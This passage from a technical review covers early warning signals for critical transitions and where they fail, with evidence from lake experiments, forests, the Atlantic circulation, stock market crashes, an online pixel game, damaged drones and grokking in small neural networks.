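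A system can also cross an ordinary fold and respond so slowly that the signals hardly show. In *No warning for slow transitions* (2021), van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer simulated four simple models with a fold (a harvested resource, a lake, a declining population and tree cover), running each setting 100 times. In the harvesting model, with 2,500 measurements before each shift, about 95% of runs showed a significant warning trend when the system responded quickly, but only about 40% did when it responded one-fifth as fast. Increasing the harvest faster had a similar effect. All runs showed a warning trend under the slowest increase, compared with 60% to 68% when the harvest increased eight times as fast. This was partly because there were fewer measurements before the faster shifts, but the signals were still harder to detect with equal numbers of measurements.

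A slow system goes through fewer recoveries in each window. It also drifts past the fold before it visibly shifts, so the stable state has already gone by the time the decline is obvious. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that the usual indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

Conditions may also change slowly for years and then suddenly speed up because something upstream has tipped. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied a slow system that drives a faster one. For example, suppose one lake drains into a second, and the second lake's nutrient inflow is half of x in the first. With the lake settings used earlier, x in the first lake rises slowly to 0.77 and then jumps to 1.64. The inflow to the second lake therefore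 rises slowly to about 0.385, where that lake's recovery rate is still 0.99, and then jumps to 0.82, past the lake's fold at 0.66. The second lake gives almost no sign of trouble until the first one tips. Similarly, if AI research accelerated abruptly and set off a shift in the economy, economic data might look normal until the research had already sped up.

### Systems with no valley, or with a narrowing one

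Some systems never settle at a resting point. A textbook example is a population that changes from x to g·x(1 − x) each generation, where x is its size as a fraction of the maximum and g sets its growth rate. At g = 4 the population fluctuates chaotically. The difference between two almost equal populations doubles each generation on average, so disturbances grow instead of dying out, and there is no recovery rate to fall. The variance is 1/8 and the lag-1 autocorrelation is zero, as for pure noise. But for any g above 4, the population eventually exceeds 1, and the next value is negative, which means extinction. At g = 4.001 this takes about 100 generations on average.

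Mathematicians call such a sudden change in a chaotic pattern a *crisis*. *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (Hastings and Wysham, 2010) describes a similar case in a simulated food chain of three species that migrate between six patches. When the environment varied little, all three coexisted in a chaotic but persistent pattern. A small increase in environmental variability wiped out the top predator, and the other two species switched to a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changed beforehand. Hastings and Wysham argue that many ecological systems have no smooth valley for the ball to roll in, because they combine nonlinear feedback with a variable environment. In another chaotic model, described in *Early warning signals*, the variance of a prey population falls as predation pushes it towards extinction. Both results come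 from models. Biologists have found chaos in some real populations, but this does not show how often chaos ends in a collapse.

Signals can also reverse in a system with an ordinary valley. Changing conditions can narrow the valley instead of flattening it, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call *critical speeding up*. Suppose k doubles while the distance d to the ridge shrinks to a third. The variance halves and the autocorrelation falls, which would normally be reassuring. But the height of the ridge, roughly kd²/2, drops by almost 80%, so a jump becomes much more likely. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore advise testing for falling indicators as well as rising ones, unless a model of the system predicts which way they will move.

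### The wrong variable, or the wrong disturbance

A system with many parts loses stability in only one direction near a fold, so an observer can miss the signal even when measuring the variable that will collapse.

In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (2013), Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos simulated a predator that eats only adult prey. The predator population collapses at a true fold when its death rate rises past about 0.553. Neither the predators nor the adult prey showed any warning signal before the collapse. The number of juvenile prey did fluctuate more strongly, but only when random changes in death rates affected the juveniles alone or each group independently. When the same random changes affected all three groups together, as a harsh season might, or when they affected only the adult prey, no group showed a warning signal and all the autocorrelations fell.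 A shortage of data cannot explain these results, because the simulations covered 50,000 time units at each step towards the fold.

This system loses stability almost entirely in the direction of juvenile numbers. Disturbing the adults pushes it in other directions, in which recovery becomes faster as the fold approaches. A warning therefore depends on which group is disturbed as well as which is measured. Fisheries often count only older fish, which in this model would miss the one group that can give a signal. Boerlijst and colleagues found two more silent shifts, one at this model's other fold and one in a more detailed model that tracks the body size of the prey. Both models came from earlier publications, and the researchers conclude that silent shifts are not extremely rare.

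### Slowing without a sudden change

*Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) uses a model in which the land's carrying capacity for vegetation determines how the vegetation responds to more grazing. With a carrying capacity of 10, the vegetation collapses at a fold. With 5.2 it declines sharply but continuously, and with 2 it declines gradually and reversibly. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gradual one. They also rose before two other kinds of bifurcation, one where grazing reduces a population smoothly to zero and one where steady predator and prey numbers start to cycle.

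The lake model gives an even more misleading example. If the strength of internal recycling is 0.4 instead of 1, there is no fold. As the inflow rises to 0.79, k falls from 1 to 0.19, the variance rises more than fivefold, and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.83. Beyond that inflow, k climbs again. Yet the lake only becomes murkier gradually, and it clears along the same path if the inflow falls. In the lake that does flip, k is still 0.35 at an inflow of 0.65, just short of the fold, so the signal there is weaker than the gradual lake's strongest signal.

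In the lake model, the stable value of x changes by 1/k for each unit of inflow, so the recovery rate k must be small wherever x responds steeply to the inflow, with or without a fold. A smooth S-shaped response has no fold, but it is steep in the middle, so recovery is slow there too. Kéfi and colleagues conclude that the signals indicate growing sensitivity to disturbance, which may be worth knowing even when no sudden change is coming.

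Variance and autocorrelation can also rise together with no change in any recovery rate. Suppose x and y each recover at a rate of 1 under noise of strength 1, and y also pushes x through a link of strength c. The variance of x is then 0.5 + c²/4. If c rises from 0 to 10, the variance of x rises from 0.5 to 25.5 and its lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.73, because a small push to y now produces a large, prolonged swing in x. Comparing the two signals can expose simple growth in the noise, but it does not help here because both rise. In a similar two-variable model with fixed decay rates, Chekroun and Lucarini found that the variance could rise from 0.6 to 1,334 and the autocorrelation to 0.9997. They describe this as more alarming than the record of a real approach to a fold.

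Finally, a system may head toward a fold but never reach it. Ashwin and colleagues show that extrapolating a trend in recovery can fail because conditions reverse before the system reaches the fold, because the system is still too far from the fold for the square-root rule to apply, or because a different part of the system becomes the least stable.

### Attempts at repair

Chekroun and Lucarini's theory covers both collapses without warning and false alarms. In it, a slow direction contributes to the response of a measured quantity in proportion to a coupling divided by its decay rate. The coupling depends on what the observer measures and on how changing conditions act on the system. If the coupling is zero, the decay rate can fall towards zero without a signal, and if the coupling grows, the signal grows even though the decay rate does not change. They conclude that no single indicator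 can work for every system.

Chekroun and Lucarini also propose a test for the false alarm. In the notation used here, it computes 2kv/s², where k is the slowest true recovery rate and v is the variance of the measured quantity. For one variable recovering on its own, v = s²/(2k), so the result is exactly 1. For the linked pair with c = 10, it is 51. They prove that the result cannot exceed 1 in systems that behave like a ball in a fixed landscape, so a higher value indicates amplification like that in the linked pair. They tried the test on simulated records. On real data, an analyst would have to estimate both k and the noise well, which is often difficult.

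To warn of rate-induced transitions, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues track how badly a linear model predicts the system's next step (*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, 2026). They fit the model to many functions of the measurements and of the changing conditions. The prediction error should grow when the system stops keeping up with those conditions. They tried the method on four simple simulated systems, a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, ten runs of a NASA climate model and five sets of real measurements.

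In the simplified Atlantic model, variance often rose even in runs that did not tip, while the new measure rose much faster in runs that did. The circulation weakened markedly in two of the ten NASA runs, and the new measure separated those two from the rest more clearly than variance or autocorrelation did, though two cases are thin evidence. The method also requires the analyst to know which changing condition matters. Its output is hard to interpret without runs that did not tip for comparison, and there are no such runs for a system that exists only once, such as the world economy.

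Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, tried to distinguish gradual losses of stability from abrupt ones. After a *supercritical* bifurcation, new stable states grow smoothly out of the old one. After a *subcritical* one, the system can jump to a distant state. Close to the old state, both follow du/dt = μu + bu³, where u is the deviation, μ rises towards zero as stability is lost, and b is negative in the supercritical case and positive in the subcritical case. Sanders and colleagues estimated b from simulated data, for a single variable and for a system that forms patterns in space. Their estimates improved with longer records, stronger noise and closeness to the bifurcation, but all three also make a subcritical system more likely to jump before the analyst has estimated b. The method has not yet been tested on real data, and it does not cover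 cases like the gradual lake, which has no bifurcation.

In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) avoided assumptions about the mechanism by training a classifier on a system's own earlier transitions. They generated thousands of artificial records resembling the data from long before and shortly before past shifts, and the classifier learned to tell the two apart. They tested it on seabed sediments, Antarctic ice, building activity in early Pueblo societies and clusters of chick heart cells. It did better than variance and autocorrelation in most of these tests. But its performance is limited by the records of past transitions, and it can't be trained this way for a transition that has never happened before.

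### A table for diagnosing a system

Several rows in this table would look the same in a single record, so an analyst needs evidence about the mechanism to choose between them. "Recovery" means the return from a small disturbance while conditions stay fixed.

| Type of change | Does recovery slow? | Does variance rise? | What else might warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a fold | Yes, mostly near the end | Yes | Rising autocorrelation; slower return in direct tests |
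| Noise-induced jump | No | Only if the noise grows | Flickering; a separate record of the disturbances |
| Single large shock | No | No | Signs of the shock itself |
| Rate-induced transition | No | Possibly, if the speed of change creeps up | A growing lag behind the expected state |
| Fold in a slowly responding system | Yes, but hard to measure in time | Weakly | Comparison of many similar units; a model of the system |
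| Fold downstream of another tipping system | Hardly, until the upstream system tips | Hardly, until the upstream system tips | Signals in the upstream system |
| Crisis in a chaotic system | There is no steady state to recover to | No, and it may fall | A model of the system; records of earlier crises |
| Narrowing valley | No, it speeds up | No, it falls | Larger test disturbances; tests for falling indicators |
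| Fold in a direction nobody measures | Yes, but only in that direction | Not in the measured variable | Measuring and disturbing other parts of the system |
| Gradual, reversible change | Yes, where the response is steep | Yes | Whether the change reverses along the same path |
| Growing noise, with no transition | No | Yes | Unchanged autocorrelation; direct recovery tests |
| Stronger links between parts, with no transition | No | Yes, and so does autocorrelation | Disturbing each part separately; Chekroun and Lucarini's test |

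## How well the signals have worked in ecosystems, climate, markets and machines

Theory alone cannot show how useful the signals are, because they can fail in so many ways. Dakos and colleagues searched the literature and found 229 papers that had tried at least one signal on real data. About 44% of them dealt with ecosystems, 23% with health, 15% with climate, 12% with societies and markets, and 8% with physical systems such as materials and power networks. Researchers found a warning in 67.8% of the papers. Another 24.7% had mixed results across several signals or datasets, and 4.8% were inconclusive. Only 3.4%, about eight papers, reported no signal or one that moved the wrong way.

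Dakos and colleagues caution against treating this as a success rate of nearly 70%. Many of the studies used simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions, and journals prefer positive results. Each team also chose its own statistical tests and thresholds, which left room to adjust them until a signal appeared. The papers tried 65 signals, 44 of which appear in only one paper. The rarely used signals mostly have good records, while variance and autocorrelation, which many teams have tried, have produced every kind of result. The rarely used signals may do better because they suit the systems they were designed for, or because researchers mainly published new signals that had worked.

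### Choosing cases because they tipped

Most of these studies looked back at systems that researchers already knew had changed. In 2012, Boettiger and Hastings explained the danger of this in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by arguing that, because an innocent person would rarely match the evidence, someone who does match it is probably guilty. But if the police have compared the evidence with a million people, several innocent ones may match. The equivalent mistake with tipping points is to learn that most collapses followed a rising signal and conclude that most rising signals lead to a collapse. Researchers can't know that without also counting the rising signals in systems that didn't change.

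Boettiger and Hastings also found a less obvious bias. They simulated systems that could jump to another state purely by chance, selected the runs that did, and computed the usual indicators. The indicators gave false warnings in these runs more often than they should have.

Random knocks can carry the ball over the ridge even when the valley keeps its shape, but the ball has to climb the slope first. In the fold equation with m = 0.25 and noise of strength 0.2, a chance jump takes about 26,000 time units on average. The final climb most likely follows the path of a recovery in reverse, and takes about two time units to go from an ordinary deviation to halfway up the ridge. In a window of 20 time units that ends at the halfway point, the climb adds roughly 40% to the variance. An analyst who collects only records that end in a jump will therefore often see the variance rise at the end, even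 though the system was never losing stability.

Experiments with several copies of a system avoid this bias, because the experimenter picks the systems before knowing what will happen to them. When such experiments are impossible, an analyst can at least compare the system that tipped with similar ones that did not.

### Lakes: one experiment and nine monitoring records

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) caused the change themselves, so they didn't have to rely on hindsight. Their lake had many small fish and few largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. Earlier experiments and a model of the lake had led them to expect that adding bass would eventually let bass take over the food web. The lake started with 39 adult bass. The team added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then produced about 1,300 young. The team compared the lake with a nearby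 one that bass already dominated, to separate the effects of the bass from those of the weather.

The small fish hid near the shore and dwindled. The tiny animals that graze on algae shifted towards larger species, and algae levels began to fluctuate. By about mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, grazers and algae.

The team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every day for three summers and computed the indicators from the previous 28 days of data. In the summer of 2009, the variance in the altered lake was at times far higher than in the reference lake. For several weeks the autocorrelation was close to one and the recovery rate close to zero. These signs returned in early summer 2010, having first appeared more than a year before the new food web was fully in place.

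This is stronger evidence than most, because the researchers had predicted both the change and the signals. But it comes from a single pair of lakes, and 28 measurements per window are enough to detect only large changes in autocorrelation. The signals also appeared after the food web had begun to reorganise, though before the transition was complete. Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal for detection. They did not test whether removing the bass at the first warning would have reversed the change. The method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which Carpenter concedes may not be practical everywhere, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*.

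The signals have worked much less well on ordinary monitoring data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied long plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Washington in the United States. They first checked which changes were critical transitions. A change qualified if the plankton shifted suddenly both over time and in response to temperature and nutrients, the values formed two distinct clusters, and there were signs of hysteresis. The team examined plant and animal plankton separately, and only four of the 18 cases qualified, each in a different lake. Several others changed abruptly without meeting all the criteria.

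O'Brien and colleagues then tested the signals on 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. For each method, they used whichever way of removing trends and seasons worked best on the transitioning lakes. This favours the signals, but most methods still did no better than chance. The best method combined several kinds of plankton and raised an alarm when an indicator moved well outside its past range. Its estimated chance of classifying a record correctly was 59% with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both estimates were so uncertain that 50% remained plausible. The classic approach, which looks for a trend in a sliding window one species at a time, scored 29% on yearly data.

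They also tried EWSNet, a neural network that learns from examples to recognise approaching transitions. In one version, it raised an alarm for 92% of the monthly series that led to a critical transition, but also for 80% of those that did not. After the researchers rescaled the data, these figures fell to 12% and 23%, so EWSNet was more likely to raise an alarm when no transition was coming. A study that included only lakes with transitions would have missed the false alarms.

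Some of these failures probably come from the data. The yearly series had between 9 and 30 values, far fewer than the hundred or more per window needed to detect even a substantial rise in autocorrelation. The monthly series were longer, but plankton can recover from a disturbance in days or weeks, so monthly samples miss most recoveries. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the theory, but it is strong evidence that lake managers can't expect the signals to work reliably on the records they have. O'Brien and colleagues advise managers to track general measures of stability instead, since these are useful whether or not a critical transition is possible.

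Lake sediments can provide much longer records. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recount that sediments from one lake show the water flickering between clear and turbid for years before it stayed turbid. They call this a robust warning, but it comes from a single lake that researchers studied because it had tipped.

### Forests and the Atlantic

Some of the most widely reported warnings concern systems that have not tipped, so nobody knows yet whether the warnings are right. According to an analysis summarised by the Planetary Security Initiative (2025), the Amazon rainforest, the Greenland ice sheet, the South American monsoon and the Atlantic overturning circulation have become less stable in recent decades.

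Much of the evidence on the Amazon comes from satellites. Boulton, Lenton and Boers reported in *Pronounced loss of Amazon rainforest resilience since the early 2000s* (2022) that autocorrelation in a satellite measure of vegetation had risen across more than three-quarters of the forest.

This rise is hard to interpret. Since 2005, the Amazon has had three droughts of a severity once expected only once a century, and such droughts change the fluctuations directly. Analysts can check for this by computing the same indicators for rainfall. If rainfall shows the same trend, the rise may only reflect the weather. But the Amazon's trees produce part of their own rain by returning water to the air. As Dakos and colleagues point out, a signal in the rainfall could therefore be part of the forest's loss of stability rather than a separate explanation for the rise. Computer models also suggest that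 the trees respond over decades, so the forest could pass a tipping point long before anyone saw it die back.

In some smaller forests, the signals can be checked against actual tree deaths. Liu and colleagues reported in *Reduced resilience as an early warning signal of forest mortality* (2019) that satellite records of Californian forests showed a loss of resilience before trees died. This is evidence that slowing can precede die-off, but it does not show that a forest has two stable states, because drought can kill trees without any fold.

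The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements of the current cover only about two decades, so they used sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 as a stand-in.

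Near a fold, the recovery rate k equals 2√m, so k² is proportional to the remaining distance m. If conditions move towards the fold at a steady pace, k² falls along a straight line, and extending that line to zero gives a date for the collapse. A small error in k changes the date greatly. For example, if k has fallen from 1 to 0.8 over the past century, k² has fallen from 1 to 0.64, and the line reaches zero in another 178 years. If k is really 0.7 now, the collapse is 96 years away, and if it is 0.9, 426 years away. The calculation also assumes that the system has a fold, that it is close enough for the square-root rule to hold, and that the pace will not change.

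In 2024, Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* that the results depend too heavily on the assumed mechanism, on how well surface temperatures represent the current, and on how researchers fill gaps in old measurements. When they applied the method to different versions of the data, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. This spread shows that the Ditlevsens' 70-year range covered only the uncertainty inside their own model, but it leaves open whether the circulation is safe.

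Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate that the circulation also responds too slowly for indicators computed over time to be reliable. Global Tipping Points (2023), a scientific assessment of such systems, notes that the collapse would take decades. It also warns that the signals can usually show that a system is losing resilience but not how far it is from the tipping point.

Some of the earliest tests used ancient climate records, which contain complete transitions. Autocorrelation rose before several abrupt shifts in these records. But researchers chose the records because the climate had tipped, so the results are open to the selection bias that Boettiger and Hastings described.

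### Markets: more variable but not slower

Stock markets allow a better test because they have crashed repeatedly and their daily prices go back more than a century. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues analysed the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They took 1,000 trading days before each crash, ending at the market's peak, removed the trend, and computed the indicators in 500-day windows. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, while autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. Two other American indexes, a German one and a British one showed much the same pattern before the more recent crashes.

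Researchers studying market crashes concluded that the crashes were noise-induced, with random shocks growing stronger beforehand. Their simulations of such a system also produced rising variance with no trend in autocorrelation.

The slowdown may be missing for another reason. Daily share prices behave much like a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the last and prices have no fixed level to return to. Subtracting a smooth trend from a random walk leaves fluctuations that return to the trend at a speed that depends on how much the analyst smoothed. Autocorrelation would then stay the same as the market became more turbulent, while variance would rise. If so, the steady autocorrelation is only weak evidence about what kind of transition a crash is.

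An index can also become more variable when its share prices move together more closely. In an average of 30 equally variable shares, the variance more than doubles if the correlation between them rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even if no single share becomes more volatile. Guttal and colleagues found that correlations between most pairs of Dow companies rose before 2008. But most individual shares also became more variable, so correlation was not the only cause.

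Unlike most studies of past crashes, the study by Guttal and colleagues also examined the years between them. In 115 years of Dow data, it found 16 periods in which variance rose almost without interruption, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9. Nine of these periods preceded a total of eight crises, with two coming before the 1929 crash. The other seven were false alarms, five of which fell between 1945 and 1970.

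Some of the nine successes were counted generously. One signal counts as a warning of the 1929 crash even though it ended in May 1927, and another preceded a crisis in Israel in 1983. Without these two, seven of the 16 signals would be successes. The warning times also varied widely. The variance began to rise nine months before the 2008 crash but more than four years before the 2000 crash, so an investor who sold at the start of the earlier signal would have missed most of the boom.

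Guttal and colleagues report that no known crisis arrived without a signal. But for the four minor crises, they seem to have started with a signal and then looked for the nearest crisis, so they would have missed any minor crisis that had no signal. The results also depend on the measure used. Most financial analysts use volatility, the variance of daily percentage changes, which did not rise consistently before the 1987 crash on the NASDAQ index or the 2000 crash on the Dow.

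*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) found statistical evidence of slowing before the crash of 1987, but mixed or insignificant results for the Asian crisis of 1997 and the crashes of 2000 and 2008. The 1987 result contradicts Guttal and colleagues, but the study gives little more reason than theirs to expect slowing before the next crash. *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?* (Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti, 2016) also found mixed results for 11 stock markets around the 2008 crisis. Rising variance is the most consistent finding, but nearly half of the strong rises on the Dow were not followed by a crash.

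In September 2015, Guttal and colleagues found strong rises in variability on the NASDAQ and the German index, and wrote that a crisis might be near if the rises continued for some months. No crash on the scale of 2008 followed in the next four years.

### An online game

In r/place, an event on Reddit, each user can change the colour of one pixel on a shared canvas every five minutes. Communities draw pictures together and defend them, and other groups sometimes overrun a picture within minutes. In the 2022 event, 10.4 million users made 160 million changes over three and a half days. Their pictures provided thousands of small systems to compare, some of which tipped while others survived.

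Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, used an online game to build a warning system. Their state variable was the share of a picture's pixels that differed from their usual colour over the previous three hours. They counted a transition when this share exceeded 35% and was at least six times its recent average. They trained a machine learning model on 24 measurements of each picture, including variance, autocorrelation, the number of active users and how fast damaged pixels returned to their usual colour.

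The model detected half of the transitions that were less than 20 minutes away, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. It did much better than variance, the best of the standard indicators. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers trained it on the 2022 event and tested it on the 2023 event.

The false alarm rate applies to each five-minute reading, so a picture in no danger would trigger a false alarm about once every two and a quarter hours on average, though the alarms may come in clusters. The model did no better than random guessing for 27% of transitions when predicting 20 minutes ahead, and for 38% when predicting one hour ahead. Some of these transitions were probably coordinated attacks, which act as a single large shock.

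The researchers also had to correct an error that would be easy to repeat elsewhere. A transition had to be six times the recent average, so very quiet pictures could meet the definition more easily. An early version of the model learned to predict transitions from this quietness, a link created by the definition rather than by how pictures fall. The researchers then excluded the moments at which this shortcut could work.

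In the corrected model, pictures close to a transition showed strong slowing, with attacks overwhelming repairs. Shortly before that, however, repairs had often been unusually fast, perhaps because defenders were responding to the first attacks. Simple pictures, and pictures that their communities had stopped changing, were also more likely to undergo a transition. Standard indicators would not have detected these last two signs, which are specific to the game.

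### Damaged drones

A drone with four rotors stays in the air only because its controller constantly measures its motion and corrects the rotors' speeds. These corrections also hide damage, so a damaged drone can stay almost perfectly on course until it suddenly flies out of control. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) tested whether slower recovery from disturbances could reveal this hidden loss of stability.

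The researchers cut pieces off a drone's propellers and compared flights with no damage, 10% damage and 15% damage. The drone consistently lost control at around 30% damage and occasionally at 15%. They recorded each rotor's speed 1,000 times a second, reduced this to 500 readings a second, and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of 300 readings (0.6 seconds). They chose rotor speed because it reflects the controller's corrections even when the drone's path looks normal.

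Across 247 drone flights of about a minute each, autocorrelation rose with damage, but the values for damaged and undamaged drones overlapped considerably. If one rotor record were picked at random from a flight with 10% damage and another from an undamaged flight, the damaged drone's record would have the higher typical autocorrelation 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 15% damage, the figure was 76%. In windy conditions, the researchers found it hard to tell 10% damage from the effect of the wind, though 15% damage still stood out.

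The signal also revealed problems that the team had not introduced. Damage to the rear rotors raised autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sat towards the back and made the rear rotors work harder. Damage on the left also had a larger effect than damage on the right, and the rear left motor ran 5°C hotter than the others. Autocorrelation also rose with damage in a second drone, which had different control software and could hover with up to 55% damage.

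The experiment shows that autocorrelation tracks damage that can lead to a crash. Because all 247 flights ended without a crash, it does not show how often an alarm would have come in time to prevent one. Van Beers and colleagues add that the signal does not indicate how much more damage a drone can take. Interpreting it also requires a healthy drone for comparison, and a drone that was nearly unstable when new could fail before the signal changed noticeably.

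### What the successes have in common

In the lake and drone experiments, researchers weakened the system in small steps towards a change they already knew was possible. According to Global Tipping Points, such knowledge is the most important condition for using the signals, and slowing should be treated as a warning only if there is independent evidence from theory, models or past records that the system can tip. Not all the Reddit pictures approached a tipping point slowly, but the model had another way to learn what came before a fall, because it had thousands of earlier examples.

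The successful studies also took measurements frequently relative to how fast conditions changed. The lake team took daily readings over three summers, and the drone team took 1,000 a second. Both teams had good reasons for choosing the variable they measured. The nine-lake study had plenty of comparisons, but its measurements were infrequent and there was no way to tell which plankton species should show the signal. The market studies had frequent measurements but no independent evidence that a crash is a fold.

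Each success depended on a comparison with something that had not tipped, whether a reference lake, an undamaged drone or thousands of surviving pictures. Such comparisons are possible for small AI training runs but not for the worldwide growth rate of AI capability.

The signals also have a more modest use, which is to compare similar ecosystems. Dakos and colleagues suggest mapping the resilience of patches of forest, for example, to find which recover most slowly and need attention first. A forester could act on such a ranking without knowing where the tipping point lies, or whether there is one.

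## Sudden learning inside neural networks

Within AI, researchers can test warning signals most directly in small neural networks. They can repeat a training run, record it at every step, disturb the network at any point, and train matching networks that never undergo the sudden change. Most of this work concerns grokking.

### Memorising first, generalising later

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 is 3. The researchers trained a network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised answers without learning to add. Thousands of steps later, with no change in the training procedure, it became almost perfect on the unseen sums too.

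Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained ten such networks on 1,881 sums each. The networks memorised the sums within about 500 steps but took 14,360 steps on average to generalise. For most of that time, accuracy was near 100% on the training sums and near chance on the others, so neither score gave any warning.

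Grokking in these experiments usually depends on *weight decay*, which shrinks the network's weights (its adjustable settings) a little at each training step. Without it, the same networks tend to memorise their training data and never go on to generalise. Researchers can use these runs as controls, which studies of market crashes and ancient climates lack.

Unlike the lake, the network has no outside condition pushing it towards a tipping point, because experimenters hold the data, learning rate and weight decay fixed during a run. If a stable state does disappear, something inside the network, such as the slowly changing size of its weights, must have the effect that nutrients have in the lake. The jump in accuracy alone does not show that this happens.

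### Taking two steps in either order

To train a network, a computer picks a small batch of examples, finds the *gradient* (the direction of weight change that raises the error fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures whether the order of two such steps matters. It matters when the gradients vary with the weights, because the step for one batch then changes the step for the next.

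For weights θ, batches A and B, gradients g_A and g_B, and a step size η of 0.001, the two results are

θ_AB = θ − ηg_A(θ) − ηg_B(θ − ηg_A(θ))

θ_BA = θ − ηg_B(θ) − ηg_A(θ − ηg_B(θ))

and the *commutator defect* is the distance between them, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

For small steps, the difference is approximately η²(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B), where H_A and H_B describe how the error surface curves for each batch. The step size then cancels, leaving curvature divided by the size of the gradient. So the defect rises when the surface becomes more curved, or when gradients shrink while the curvature stays the same. Gradients shrink once a network has memorised its examples, so part of the signal may only reflect the end of memorisation.

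Xu raises an alarm when the median of five measurements exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum of 20. The networks were *transformers*, the design behind today's language models. They learned two tasks, SCAN and Dyck. In SCAN, a network with about 1.5 million parameters turned commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In Dyck, a network with about 150,000 parameters read a row of brackets and reported how many were open at each point. It trained on only 50 rows.

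Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of those 12 and never came in the twelfth. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked, and Xu's run-by-run results show an alarm before grokking in all 15, although the main text and the fitted curve include only 14. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

Xu also fitted a scaling law in which the lead time is proportional to the grokking step raised to a power α. This exponent was 1.18 for SCAN, 1.13 for Dyck and 1.27 in earlier work on modular arithmetic. Because α exceeds one, the alarm comes after a smaller fraction of the steps to grokking in slower runs. At the slowest learning rates, that fraction was at most 5%.

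This law can hold only over a limited range, because its exponent is above one and a lead time can't be longer than the run itself. Xu's fitted values give a lead of about 140,000 steps for the slowest SCAN run, which grokked after 115,000 steps, and about 71,000 for the slowest Dyck run, which grokked after 68,000.

Any event that happens early in every run can also give a long lead. On SCAN, the alarm always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. By the same measure, memorisation itself gave a lead of about 96% of the run in Truong and colleagues' experiments. The alarm also gives little information about when grokking will happen. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, it came at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

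### Pushing the network

Xu also intervened in training by pushing some networks along the direction in which the two orders of steps differ, or by repeatedly adding noise at right angles to the gradient. In other networks, Xu suppressed movement outside the main directions the network had followed in an earlier run.

On Dyck, a single push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and suppression delayed it to about step 4,500. On SCAN, the push was too disruptive, and the network did not grok within its training budget. Noise led to grokking at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in normal runs. Xu calls this 32% faster than the fastest normal run, but those step counts give about 11%. One form of suppression delayed grokking to about step 28,500, and a milder penalty on the same movement prevented it.

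Suppression slowed or stopped grokking on every task, which Xu takes as evidence that the suppressed movement is necessary. This conclusion is modest, because keeping a network out of most directions would hamper almost any learning. A control experiment on modular arithmetic strengthens it somewhat. Confining a network entirely to 16 directions stopped grokking whether the directions were learned or random. At partial strength, confinement to the learned directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while confinement to random ones changed the timing by fewer than 50. Pushes had no effect on modular arithmetic, where all 27 networks grokked at about the usual time.

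### Alarms in networks that never grok

The modular arithmetic results come from a companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), which makes more cautious claims about prediction. Xu trained networks of about 290,000 parameters on six operations. The networks learned four of them, including addition and multiplication, by grokking, but never generalised on the other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab. In all 12 grokking runs at the standard learning rate, the defect began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

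But the defect also rose in the networks that never grokked, reaching 30 to 50 times its starting level, compared with 500 to 2,000 times in those that did. The two groups overlapped early on, when a warning would have been useful, and had separated by the end. With three runs for each operation, 12 of the 18 runs grokked. If the alarm went off in all 18, as Xu's account implies, it was right two-thirds of the time, no better than predicting grokking for every run.

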